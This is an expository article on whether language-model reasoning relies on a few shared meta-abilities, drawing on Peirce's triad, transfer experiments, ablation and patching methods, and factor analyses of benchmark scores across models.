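# Meta-abilities behind reasoning in language models and how they might be identified

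## The claim that general reasoning rests on a few shared abilities

Language models can solve problems in mathematics, programming, science and formal logic, but researchers disagree about what a model acquires when it gets better at reasoning. Some propose that its performance rests on a handful of meta-abilities, which are reasoning abilities that many different tasks draw on, so that improving or damaging one affects all of those tasks. The usual candidates are deduction (deriving what follows from given rules and assumptions), induction (inferring a general rule from examples) and abduction (inferring the assumption that best explains an observation, given rules). A task-specific skill, by contrast, helps with only one kind of task or format. If meta-abilities exist, a developer could strengthen them on cheap machine-generated puzzles and expect gains in unrelated fields; otherwise,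 each field probably needs its own training data.

One experiment shows why the question is hard to settle. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with about seven billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and trained it further on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics problems. They then gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems from a test called OlymMATH-Hard. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 16% to 36%, so it could occasionally solve a wider range of problems. But the success rate of a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%, so the trained model still failed on nearly every attempt.

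Maniparambil and colleagues interpret their result roughly this way. Puzzles and mathematics may use the same operations, such as trying an assumption, working out its consequences and starting again when they clash, and the puzzle training may have strengthened those operations. But the model had already seen plenty of mathematics in its earlier training, and the puzzles may only have taught it to use that knowledge more patiently. The puzzle training also began by teaching the model to reproduce correct puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. That stage alone raised the score from 16% to 23%. On AIME25, an easier set of competition problems, it raised the 32-attempt score from 34.0% to 73.1%, and later training added less than four points. A good part of the gain may therefore come from imitating how DeepSeek Reasoner writes out solutions. The whole result also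 comes from one starting model.

In an earlier experiment, *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a different seven-billion-weight model without a teacher. It learned by trial and reward on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Relative to its starting level, the model's accuracy rose by 125% on AIME and by 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Xie and colleagues concluded that it had developed "abstract problem-solving schemata". But its average answer also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and part of the reward was for formatting the answer correctly. Longer answers and better formatting might have raised its mathematics scores without any improvement in deduction. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trains models on many families of generated reasoning tasks,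 attributes the rapid early gains in most of them to both format learning and real skill.

### Hypothesis, rule and observation

*Beyond 'Aha!'* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known version of this proposal. Other groups had noticed that reward-based training sometimes makes a model start correcting itself or abandoning dead ends, which they nicknamed the "aha moment", but nobody could predict when this would happen. Hu and colleagues suggested training the underlying abilities deliberately and named three "domain-general reasoning meta-abilities": deduction, induction and abduction.

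Their scheme has three elements: a hypothesis H, a rule R and an observation O. Each kind of inference starts from two of them and supplies the third. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept this scheme in the peer-reviewed version, published in the Findings of the ACL. To illustrate it with a bus timetable, let R be "the number 9 does not run on public holidays", H be "today is a public holiday" and O be "no number 9 comes this morning".

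| Inference | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | H + R → O | A resident knows the timetable and knows that today is a holiday, and concludes that no bus will come. |
| Induction | H + O → R | A newcomer without a timetable notices that the bus failed to come on each of the last six holidays, and concludes that it never runs on holidays. |
| Abduction | O + R → H | A visitor who knows the timetable waits an hour in vain, and concludes that today must be a holiday. |

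Only the resident's conclusion is certain, given her premises. The newcomer may have encountered six coincidences, and the visitor's bus may have broken down.

Sorting inferences by the missing element classifies problems, but it does not show that a model has a distinct ability for each class. A model could solve all three kinds of problem by one procedure, or by hundreds of small ones. Hu and colleagues tried to support the claim of distinct abilities by training separate copies of a model on synthetic puzzles of each kind, but the classes still overlap somewhat. They describe solving their deduction puzzles as a loop in which the solver assumes some truth values, derives the consequences, runs into a contradiction and revises the assumption. Forming and revising assumptions looks a good deal like abduction.

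The triad comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Before about 1865, logicians commonly divided arguments into deductive and inductive ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Sanders Peirce*. Peirce split the inductive class in two by swapping the lines of a syllogism. His deduction runs from a Rule (all the balls in this urn are red) and a Case (these balls come from this urn) to a Result (these balls are red). Swapping the Result with the Rule gives induction, which argues from the sample to the whole urn. Swapping the Result with the Case gives abduction, which uses the colour of the balls to guess where they came from. Hu and colleagues' H is Peirce's Case and their O is his Result. Peirce set this out in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), published in *Popular Science Monthly*, where he called abduction "hypothesis".

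Peirce later used the three words for phases of scientific method: abduction proposes an explanation, deduction derives predictions from it, and induction covers all the testing of those predictions. Hu and colleagues follow his early usage in their formulas and his later usage in their picture of a closed loop of hypothesis, test and revision. The difference affects how to read their results, because a model that learns to find the rule behind a number sequence has practised induction in the early sense, and this may tell us little about how well it tests a conjecture. Peirce also had trouble separating the three. He wavered over whether arguments from analogy were inductions or abductions, and in a Lowell Lecture, *MS 475-476* (1903), he insisted that the three processes were absolutely disparate while admitting that work on induction had once made him forget what was distinctive about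 abduction.

### Other ways of dividing reasoning

Peirce's triad is one of several divisions in current use. Some researchers sort the visible steps of a written solution by behaviour, such as planning, checking or backtracking. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), for example, uses labels that include restating the question, setting up and planning. Others look for elementary operations. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) name five: calculation, enumeration, simulation, fact retrieval and diagnostic checking. In their worked example, someone pulls a block on a spring away from its rest position and releases it. To find the block's top speed, the solver retrieves the law of energy conservation for a spring, simulates the motion as stored energy turns into movement, calculates the speed, and checks the units. Enumeration, which means listing all possible cases, isn't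 needed here but is central to counting problems. A failure in any needed operation makes the answer wrong, and Bai and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a composition of such skills rather than a single property.

Reasoning can instead be divided by cognitive domain, meaning the kind of content it deals with. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, survey more than 300 papers under nine headings, including mathematical, commonsense, visual and temporal, and code reasoning. Some other headings, such as reasoning with external tools, describe a method more than a kind of thought.

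These divisions overlap but do not match. Calculation is a form of deduction, and checking can follow a deduction, an induction or an abduction. Retrieving the law for a spring does not fit anywhere in the H, R, O scheme, although the solver cannot start without it. Evidence for one division therefore does not necessarily support another. If disabling some part of a model stopped it from checking its work and lowered its scores on every test, this would support a shared ability to check, but would leave open whether the model handles deduction and abduction separately. The number of abilities a study reports also depends partly on how many labels the researcher chose at the start.

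Meta-abilities differ from metacognition, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, define as the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own cognition. This includes judging how likely an answer is to be right and changing strategy when it is probably wrong. The "meta" in meta-ability refers to generality across tasks and doesn't imply self-monitoring. A model could infer rules from examples very well in every subject and still be very bad at predicting which of its inferences are wrong. Checking can involve both kinds of ability, since redoing a sum is an ordinary step of reasoning, but deciding which sum to redo involves a judgement about one's own reliability. Liu and colleagues note that papers on language models often use "metacognition" for any reflection on an answer followed by revision, which makes metacognition harder to distinguish from meta-abilities.

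### Four rival accounts

The simplest account is that a model has one general reasoning ability, which may be stronger or weaker, and that deduction, checking and algebra are uses of it rather than separate abilities. On this account, puzzle training helps with mathematics because both exercise the same ability. The account is often accompanied by the idea of a general factor, taken from research on human intelligence, which is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

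Hu and colleagues hold that reasoning in many domains draws on the same few abilities. Bai and colleagues take a similar view, but their list of five operations is different. On this view, the puzzles helped because they exercised an ability that olympiad problems also need, and a puzzle that exercised a different ability might have helped less.

A third position is that each domain has its own ability, so a model good at mathematics became so through mathematical training, which would help it little elsewhere. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports results that fit this position. Its experiments train a model by reward on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and test it on the others. Accuracy on the logic test reached about 97% after training on logic, but mostly levelled off at roughly 30% after training on other subjects. The paper conjectures that the model needed direct practice in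 logic and puzzles because they were rare in its original training data. If so, the gap reflects how much the model had seen and is not necessarily evidence of separate abilities. The result also seems to conflict with the opening case, where training on puzzles improved mathematics, but both can be true because transfer may be easier in one direction than in the other.

Finally, a model may have a very large collection of small, overlapping skills. Training on one task would then help with another to the extent that the two share skills, and no short list of abilities would explain the pattern. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) reports that training on geometry raised scores on two levels of geometry problems by 6.1 and 2.4 points, while training on algebra raised the same geometry scores by 13.6 and 4.2. Training on topology lowered scores in algebra and analysis, in one case by 7.3 points.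 If reasoning rested on a single general ability, we would not expect practice in one branch to harm another, although training can also do harm for other reasons, such as overwriting something useful. Anand and colleagues lean towards this view when they call reasoning in language models "a family of scaffolded behaviors".

A model might combine broad abilities with narrow skills, such as a general ability to follow long chains of steps and many tricks that work only in geometry. If narrow skills overlap heavily enough, together they will behave in many tests just as a few broad abilities would.

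### The parts of a model and how training changes them

All four accounts are about what happens inside a network, and much of the evidence comes from reading or altering its parts. A language model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Inside the model, a list of several thousand numbers, written h below, represents each token. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of the size in the opening case. Each layer updates it twice (leaving out some rescaling):

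h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores earlier tokens for relevance and adds information from those that score highly, so a model completing "so today must be a" can draw on a mention of holidays three lines above. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron uses the running list of numbers to compute a single number, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. Because every component adds to the same list, a researcher can delete one neuron's contribution or add a new pattern and see how performance on different tasks changes.

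Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every text once training ends. The activations, which include h and the outputs of the neurons, are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. If a model can do abduction, the weights must somehow store that ability, and some trace of it should appear in the activations when a problem calls for abduction.

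Models that reason at length write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each token becomes input for the next prediction, so the text works as scratch paper and lets the model do more computation on a problem. Anand and colleagues caution that these steps can be a plausible story composed after the fact and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

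A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Two kinds of further training matter for the experiments on shared abilities. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. For a question x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

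which is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the example in turn. The model thus learns the wording and the habits of whoever wrote the examples, along with their conclusions.

Reinforcement learning supplies no example answer. The model writes several answers of its own to the same question, and a program scores each one, usually by checking the final result. In a common version, which Hu and colleagues use, an answer with score r receives the advantage

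A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score of the group and σ its standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. It can only reinforce what the model already manages now and then, which is why Maniparambil and colleagues, whose model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, had to begin with imitation. It also reinforces everything in a successful answer, including length and layout that had nothing to do with the success.

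## What would distinguish a shared ability from many task skills

Researchers infer a model's capacity for deduction from its answers to particular questions, because they cannot observe the capacity directly. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as openness to experience, and they call the unobservable quantity a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct researchers want to measure.

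Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates two kinds of evidence for a shared ability with MATH and FrontierMath, both tests of mathematics. If they measure the same skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. Such agreement between different tests of one ability is called convergent evidence. But if MATH scores track FrontierMath scores no more closely than they track scores on a geography quiz, we have no reason to speak of a specifically mathematical ability. So researchers also need discriminant evidence, which shows that scores on tests of different abilities are less closely related than scores on tests of the same ability.

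The four accounts of reasoning differ on which tasks should be grouped together. The table gives their predictions for five tests. Ablation means disabling part of a model to see which tasks it then performs worse on. A component is any such part, for example a neuron.

| Test | One general ability | A few meta-abilities | One ability per domain | Many small skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores across models | All reasoning tests rank models alike | Deduction tests agree best with other deduction tests, in any subject | Tests in one subject agree best, whatever the inference | Agreement depends on shared skills and forms no clear groups |
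| Transfer after training | Every reasoning task gains | Tasks that need the trained ability gain, in any subject | Tasks in the trained subject gain | Gains are uneven and largest on close relatives of the trained task |
| Selective damage after ablation | All reasoning suffers together | One kind of inference suffers in every subject | One subject suffers in every kind of inference | Losses are small and scattered |
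| Improvement after adding a component | All reasoning improves | One kind of inference improves in every subject | One subject improves | Only close relatives of the source task improve |
| Reuse across wording and subject | All reasoning uses the same component | Each kind of inference has its own component, whatever the wording or subject | Each subject has its own component | Each task uses its own mixture, with partial overlap |

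The predictions about ablation, addition and reuse also assume that an ability sits in parts of the model small enough to isolate. If a model had a general capacity for deduction that used most of its weights, removing any single part would barely affect that capacity. Failure in these tests is therefore stronger evidence against a localised meta-ability than against meta-abilities in general.

### Scores across models

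The case for a separate deduction ability would weaken if deduction tests correlated no better with one another than with induction tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in broader categories when it compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests often agreed with rankings on knowledge tests as strongly as with each other. The paper also tried to predict which individual questions each model would answer correctly. Giving each model separate ability scores for a reasoning test and a knowledge test improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it separate scores for two reasoning tests improved them by 0.016.

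Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests are scored in the same way. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two deduction tests might therefore disagree because a program marks one and a language model marks the other. The classic remedy in psychology is a crossed design, which measures every ability by every method. For example, the bus timetable that illustrated the triad of Hu and colleagues could be used for deduction, induction and abduction questions, each in a multiple-choice and a free-answer version. We would learn little about inference if the scores grouped by format.

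Model size is another hidden cause. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities will correlate across models because both grow with size. Kearns warns that factor analysis, the usual statistical tool for extracting abilities from scores, can end up measuring size instead of ability.

### Gains after training

Training experiments avoid part of this problem because they compare the same model before and after training. The clearest evidence against a deductive meta-ability would be if training on one deduction task improved no other deduction task. An equal gain on every task, deductive or not, would also count against it, and would suggest a general ability or something unrelated to reasoning.

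Answer format is the most mundane candidate. Marking programs often look for the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and miss correct answers elsewhere. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, merely for producing a boxed expression. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. One can estimate the effect of format by marking each answer twice, strictly (only the trained format counts) and leniently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03, so about three quarters of the apparent transfer was formatting.

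*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that even random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for genuine rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME competition. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another explanation is that training amplified a habit of code-like reasoning that the model already had. It remains unclear which is right, but what a model has already learned clearly affects how much it gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two saved stages of the same OLMo-2 model gained different amounts from training on identical answers with identical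 random rewards.

A control run can remove some of these effects. In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains one copy of a model on one deduction task and a second copy with rewards for format alone, then measures the gains of both in percentage points.

| Invented figures | Trained deduction task | Other deduction tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after deduction training | 20 | 12 | 5 |
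| Gain after rewards for format alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What remains after subtraction | 16 | 8 | 1 |

Format accounts for four fifths of the gain on unrelated tasks but only a third of the gain on the other deduction tasks. Of the 16 points that format does not explain, half carry over to the other deduction tasks and almost none to the unrelated ones. This favours a shared deductive ability over a single general one, provided that the unrelated tasks also require reasoning. We would not expect a general reasoning ability to improve scores on spelling tests, for example.

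The result is less decisive against the other two accounts. If all the "other deduction tasks" were logic puzzles, a separate ability for logic would produce the same numbers, so some of the tasks should involve deduction in other domains, such as law or biology. The average gain of 8 also fits more than one account. Gains of 7, 9, 8 and 8 on four deduction tasks would suggest a broad ability. Gains of 18, 15, 1 and −2 have the same average, but many small overlapping skills would explain them better if the two large gains came from the puzzles most like the training task.

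The discriminant evidence depends on the 7-point gap between 8 and 1, and measuring that gap reliably also takes more data than one might expect. With 500 questions in each group and scores near 50%, sampling error alone gives the gap a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, assuming the four scores behind it are independent. About 800 questions per group would reduce the margin to 7 points. Repeating the training from different random starting points would probably add more variation.

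Subtracting the control run's result removes only the effects it shares with the deduction run. Deduction training may also lengthen answers, which a reward for format won't do, so any effect of longer answers would remain after the subtraction. The researcher would need another control with answers of matching length, and test problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### Removing and adding components

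Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Adding a component, or restoring it in a model that is failing, tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why neither property implies the other. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" shows which components carry the identity of the landmark.

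Suppose a deduction requires one component to retrieve the rule and another to apply it. Disabling either one breaks the deduction, but if both are faulty, restoring only one does not fix it. Now suppose two components can each do the whole deduction. If both are faulty, restoring either one is enough. But disabling only one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who only ablated components one at a time would miss both.

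Ablation results would count against a deductive meta-ability if every component needed for deduction in one subject turned out to be unnecessary for deduction in other subjects. The usual false positive for a shared ability is general damage. An ablation could lower scores on twenty reasoning tasks just because the model can no longer write coherent sentences. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on easy language tasks and by comparing the results with random ablations of the same size.

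Even if the ablation harms deduction and spares factual recall, this may only be because deduction is harder and any damage hurts harder tasks first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one function but not another, and a second lesion does the reverse. The standard example, given in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. Language models can show similar selectivity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling neurons selective for a task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% in other domains, averaged over six models. But the domains include language and physical reasoning,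 so this result tells us little about whether deduction and abduction can be impaired separately.

Even a double dissociation does not establish separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports one between concrete and abstract words in an artificial network with no separable components. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the network's recurrent (looping) connections and relied less on its feed-forward ones. Damage to the recurrent connections therefore hurt concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, although both kinds of word used the whole system. Deduction and induction problems could also rely on parts of a shared system to different degrees, for instance because one kind draws on more earlier lines of text.

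Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a single-mechanism network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries thousands of ablations and reports the two most opposite ones will find some contrast in almost any network. It is safer to choose the components on one set of tasks and then test them on another.

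Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When researchers disable some attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention step), other heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes a main circuit first, then looks for components that become important without it.

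Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the picture of backups switching on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, in which one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength λ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how far some later component r supported the verdict:

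E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the support that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ_r is a fixed slope. For 52 of the 81 components they tested, the slope was reliably negative, so the component already opposes the main neurons in the undamaged model. Weakening the main neurons weakens this opposition, so the verdict survives better than expected even though no new component has become active. The formula also shows why ablation studies can disagree. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt corresponds to different values of λ, and so removes different amounts of signal.

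Adding a component can also produce false positives. If the addition helps only with the task it came from, that counts against a meta-ability, but a wider improvement could still have little to do with inference. A component late in the network may simply carry the finished answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that passes on "Nobel" and a later neuron that detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient by itself because that output already includes the head's contribution. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, may improve results by making the model write longer answers or use knowledge it already had. Useful comparisons are a random addition of the same size and an unaltered model that writes equally long answers.

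### Reuse, and what a label needs

If a component takes part in deductions about buses, contracts and enzymes, in several phrasings, it is a better candidate for a meta-ability than one that responds only to "if" and "therefore". The chief confound is shared vocabulary. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give a neat example: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," has the valid continuation "Sam made dinner". Two known circuits can produce it without any logic. One picks the name that has not yet appeared twice, and the other copies the words that followed this name earlier. (The heads in this copying circuit are called induction heads, but they have nothing to do with inferring rules from examples.)

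The same circuits would continue "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," with "Ann had lunch", which is a fallacy. Chan and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,600 prompts of each form, and most models usually completed both forms this way. A researcher who used only valid arguments could find these circuits active in several logical forms and mistake them for a reusable deductive component, so tests should pair each valid argument with an invalid one made of the same words.

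The amount of reuse found also depends on the measure. One measure is how many components two tasks share, and another is whether the circuit for one task can perform the other when it runs alone. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for grammatical and other uses of language, and finds evidence of separation only on the second measure. Shared components can do different jobs in different tasks, so overlap by itself is rather weak evidence of a shared ability.

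Showing that a component matters for one induction task is not enough to label it "induction". If the task is to continue 2, 6, 18, the component might multiply, recognise number sequences or copy a layout. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term "content validity" to describe how well a test covers all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. For induction, this would mean adding tasks such as finding the rule that changes one word into another, or the property shared by a set of coloured shapes. The less these tasks have in common apart from the need to find a rule, the fewer other explanations there are for a component that matters for all of them.

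Results from a single task can be misleading, as an experiment on language disorders shows. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble those of people with a given type of aphasia, according to a classifier. Of 18 such sets, only one produced the intended impairment on both tasks tested, one about Cinderella and the other about a sandwich. It would have been wrong to call the other 17 "the aphasia heads", and a set of "abduction heads" found on one kind of detective puzzle could likewise fail to affect abduction on other tasks.

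### From one model to another

A component might pass all these tests and still exist in only one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of small open models. He compared nine training runs, with different random starting weights, at each of four model sizes. Such heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about two billion tokens of training, but their layer varied considerably. Finding that a particular head in layer 3 performs some function is therefore weak evidence about where that function is performed in another model, even one with the same architecture and data. The finding that *some* head performs it is more likely to hold in other models, and that would be enough for a meta-ability.

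Further training may change the mechanisms themselves, as well as their location. Chan and colleagues point out that many circuit studies use base models, which have had only pretraining and may not be geared toward correct answers. They argue that we can't assume the same mechanisms operate after a model has learned to follow instructions.

Testing more models helps, but not in proportion to their number. Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population, because developers may release only those that do well in internal tests and the available models change quickly. Many models are also closely related, so five variants of one base model are closer to one independent observation than to five. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole model families, rather than single models, when they estimate the uncertainty of their correlations.

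## Patterns of benchmark scores across many models

Developers and independent testers publish benchmark scores for hundreds of models, so correlations between benchmarks are the easiest evidence to obtain on whether reasoning depends on one ability, a few or many. The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this. Researchers now apply the method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

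### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a small example, with scores for 19 models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K and MATH (school-level and competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science). The analyst first standardises each column, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model, and then computes the correlation for each pair of tests. The five tests in this example form ten pairs, and all ten correlations are positive.

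Factor analysis then treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, the factors, plus a remainder:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's standardised scores and f is its list of levels on the factors. The loadings, L, express how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever is specific to a test, including measurement error. Written out for model i, test j and two factors, the equation is

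xᵢⱼ = Lⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + Lⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + eᵢⱼ.

The analyst sees only the scores and has to estimate the loadings from the correlations. If there is one factor and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they are both logic tests and correlate at 0.9 instead, they have something else in common, and a second factor may be needed. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first test and 64% in the second.

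To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often look at principal components, which are weighted combinations of the tests, each chosen in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures its variance in units of one test, so the eigenvalues for five tests sum to 5. Krakauer's first is 4.50, or 90% of the total, and his second is 0.35. An old rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, because a smaller one explains less variance than a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, shuffles each column of the table thousands of times to destroy any relation between the tests, and keeps only components with eigenvalues larger than 95% of the corresponding ones from the shuffled tables. The thresholds were 2.06 for Krakauer's first eigenvalue and 1.48 for his second, so he kept one factor. The two rules give different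 results for his analysis of six tests and nine models, where the second eigenvalue was 1.49, above 1 but below the shuffled threshold of 1.92.

Different sets of factors can also explain the same correlations. An analyst who finds one factor for mathematics and another for language could replace them with "overall strength" and "better at mathematics than at language" and reproduce the correlations exactly. The analyst has to use judgement to choose between such descriptions and to name the factors.

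### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first analysis of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found that three factors together explained 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of ordinary text) and reasoning. GSM8K and MATH had loadings of 0.96 and 0.86 on the reasoning factor, and two artificial pattern-matching tasks also loaded heavily on it.

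This seems to be evidence of a reasoning ability that several kinds of task share, but it offers little evidence of a deductive one. The two tasks that Burnell and colleagues labelled deductive loaded on the reasoning factor at only 0.40 and 0.28, and a second, Bayesian analysis grouped them with comprehension. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can recognise false statements, and BBQ, a test of social bias, had the highest loadings. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex induction.

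The reasoning factor may mostly reflect which tasks two OpenAI models happened to do unusually well. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for nearly four fifths of all the variation in the factor. The statistical fit was also poor. The solution reached 0.70 on one common index, and Kearns notes that social scientists conventionally require at least 0.90.

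In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, they expected a general factor with four group factors below it: abstract reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. That factor model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest why. They had classed HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as abstract reasoning, together with two sets of mathematical problems. But HellaSwag correlated with those sets at only 0.45 and 0.58, and at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as reading.

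A single factor did not fit well either, so Ilić and Gignac eventually settled on a model with a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. The final model's good fit is weaker evidence than usual because they adjusted the model after seeing how earlier versions failed on the same data.

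More recent benchmarks give a simpler result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks that covered areas including competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks had high loadings on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

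### A general factor that changes over time

Krakauer mainly studies how the general factor develops. His full table has 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of its cells are empty, so the five-test analysis includes only 19 models. His first component explains 90% of the variance in their scores, but some of that reflects progress over time. MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year and MMLU scores by about 9, and any two tests whose scores rise over the years will correlate. He therefore fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed the deviations. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and the average correlation between tests was 0.71. Models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date thus tended to be unusually good at science and programming too.

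Krakauer then compared models released close together. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He thinks that developers all relied on larger models and more data in the first period and then began to specialise. That is plausible, but the drop may also reflect higher scores, since the average rose from 59% to 80% and tests correlate less when many models approach full marks. His significance tests support a general factor in each period, but they do not directly compare the 92% with the 77%, and each figure is based on only seven models.

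For models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length, the share on a four-test version fell to 64%, and a second component appeared. This result rests on four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions, however many abilities they have. Krakauer treats the second component as only suggestive.

### Why the number of factors differs

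The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Principal components include the variance specific to each test, whereas factor analysis tries to separate it out, so the two methods give different percentages for the same correlations. A simple formula allows a fairer comparison. If K tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must explain at least

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

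of the variance. The last column of the table applies this formula to each study.

| Study | Models and tests | Average correlation | Factors kept | Reported share of variance | Minimum share of one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 0.56 | Three, correlated | 82% for all three | 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 0.73 | One general, one narrower | 66% for the general factor | 75% |
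| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | About 0.75, from the loadings | One | 75% | 77% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 models, 5 tests | 0.71 | One | 77% | 77% |

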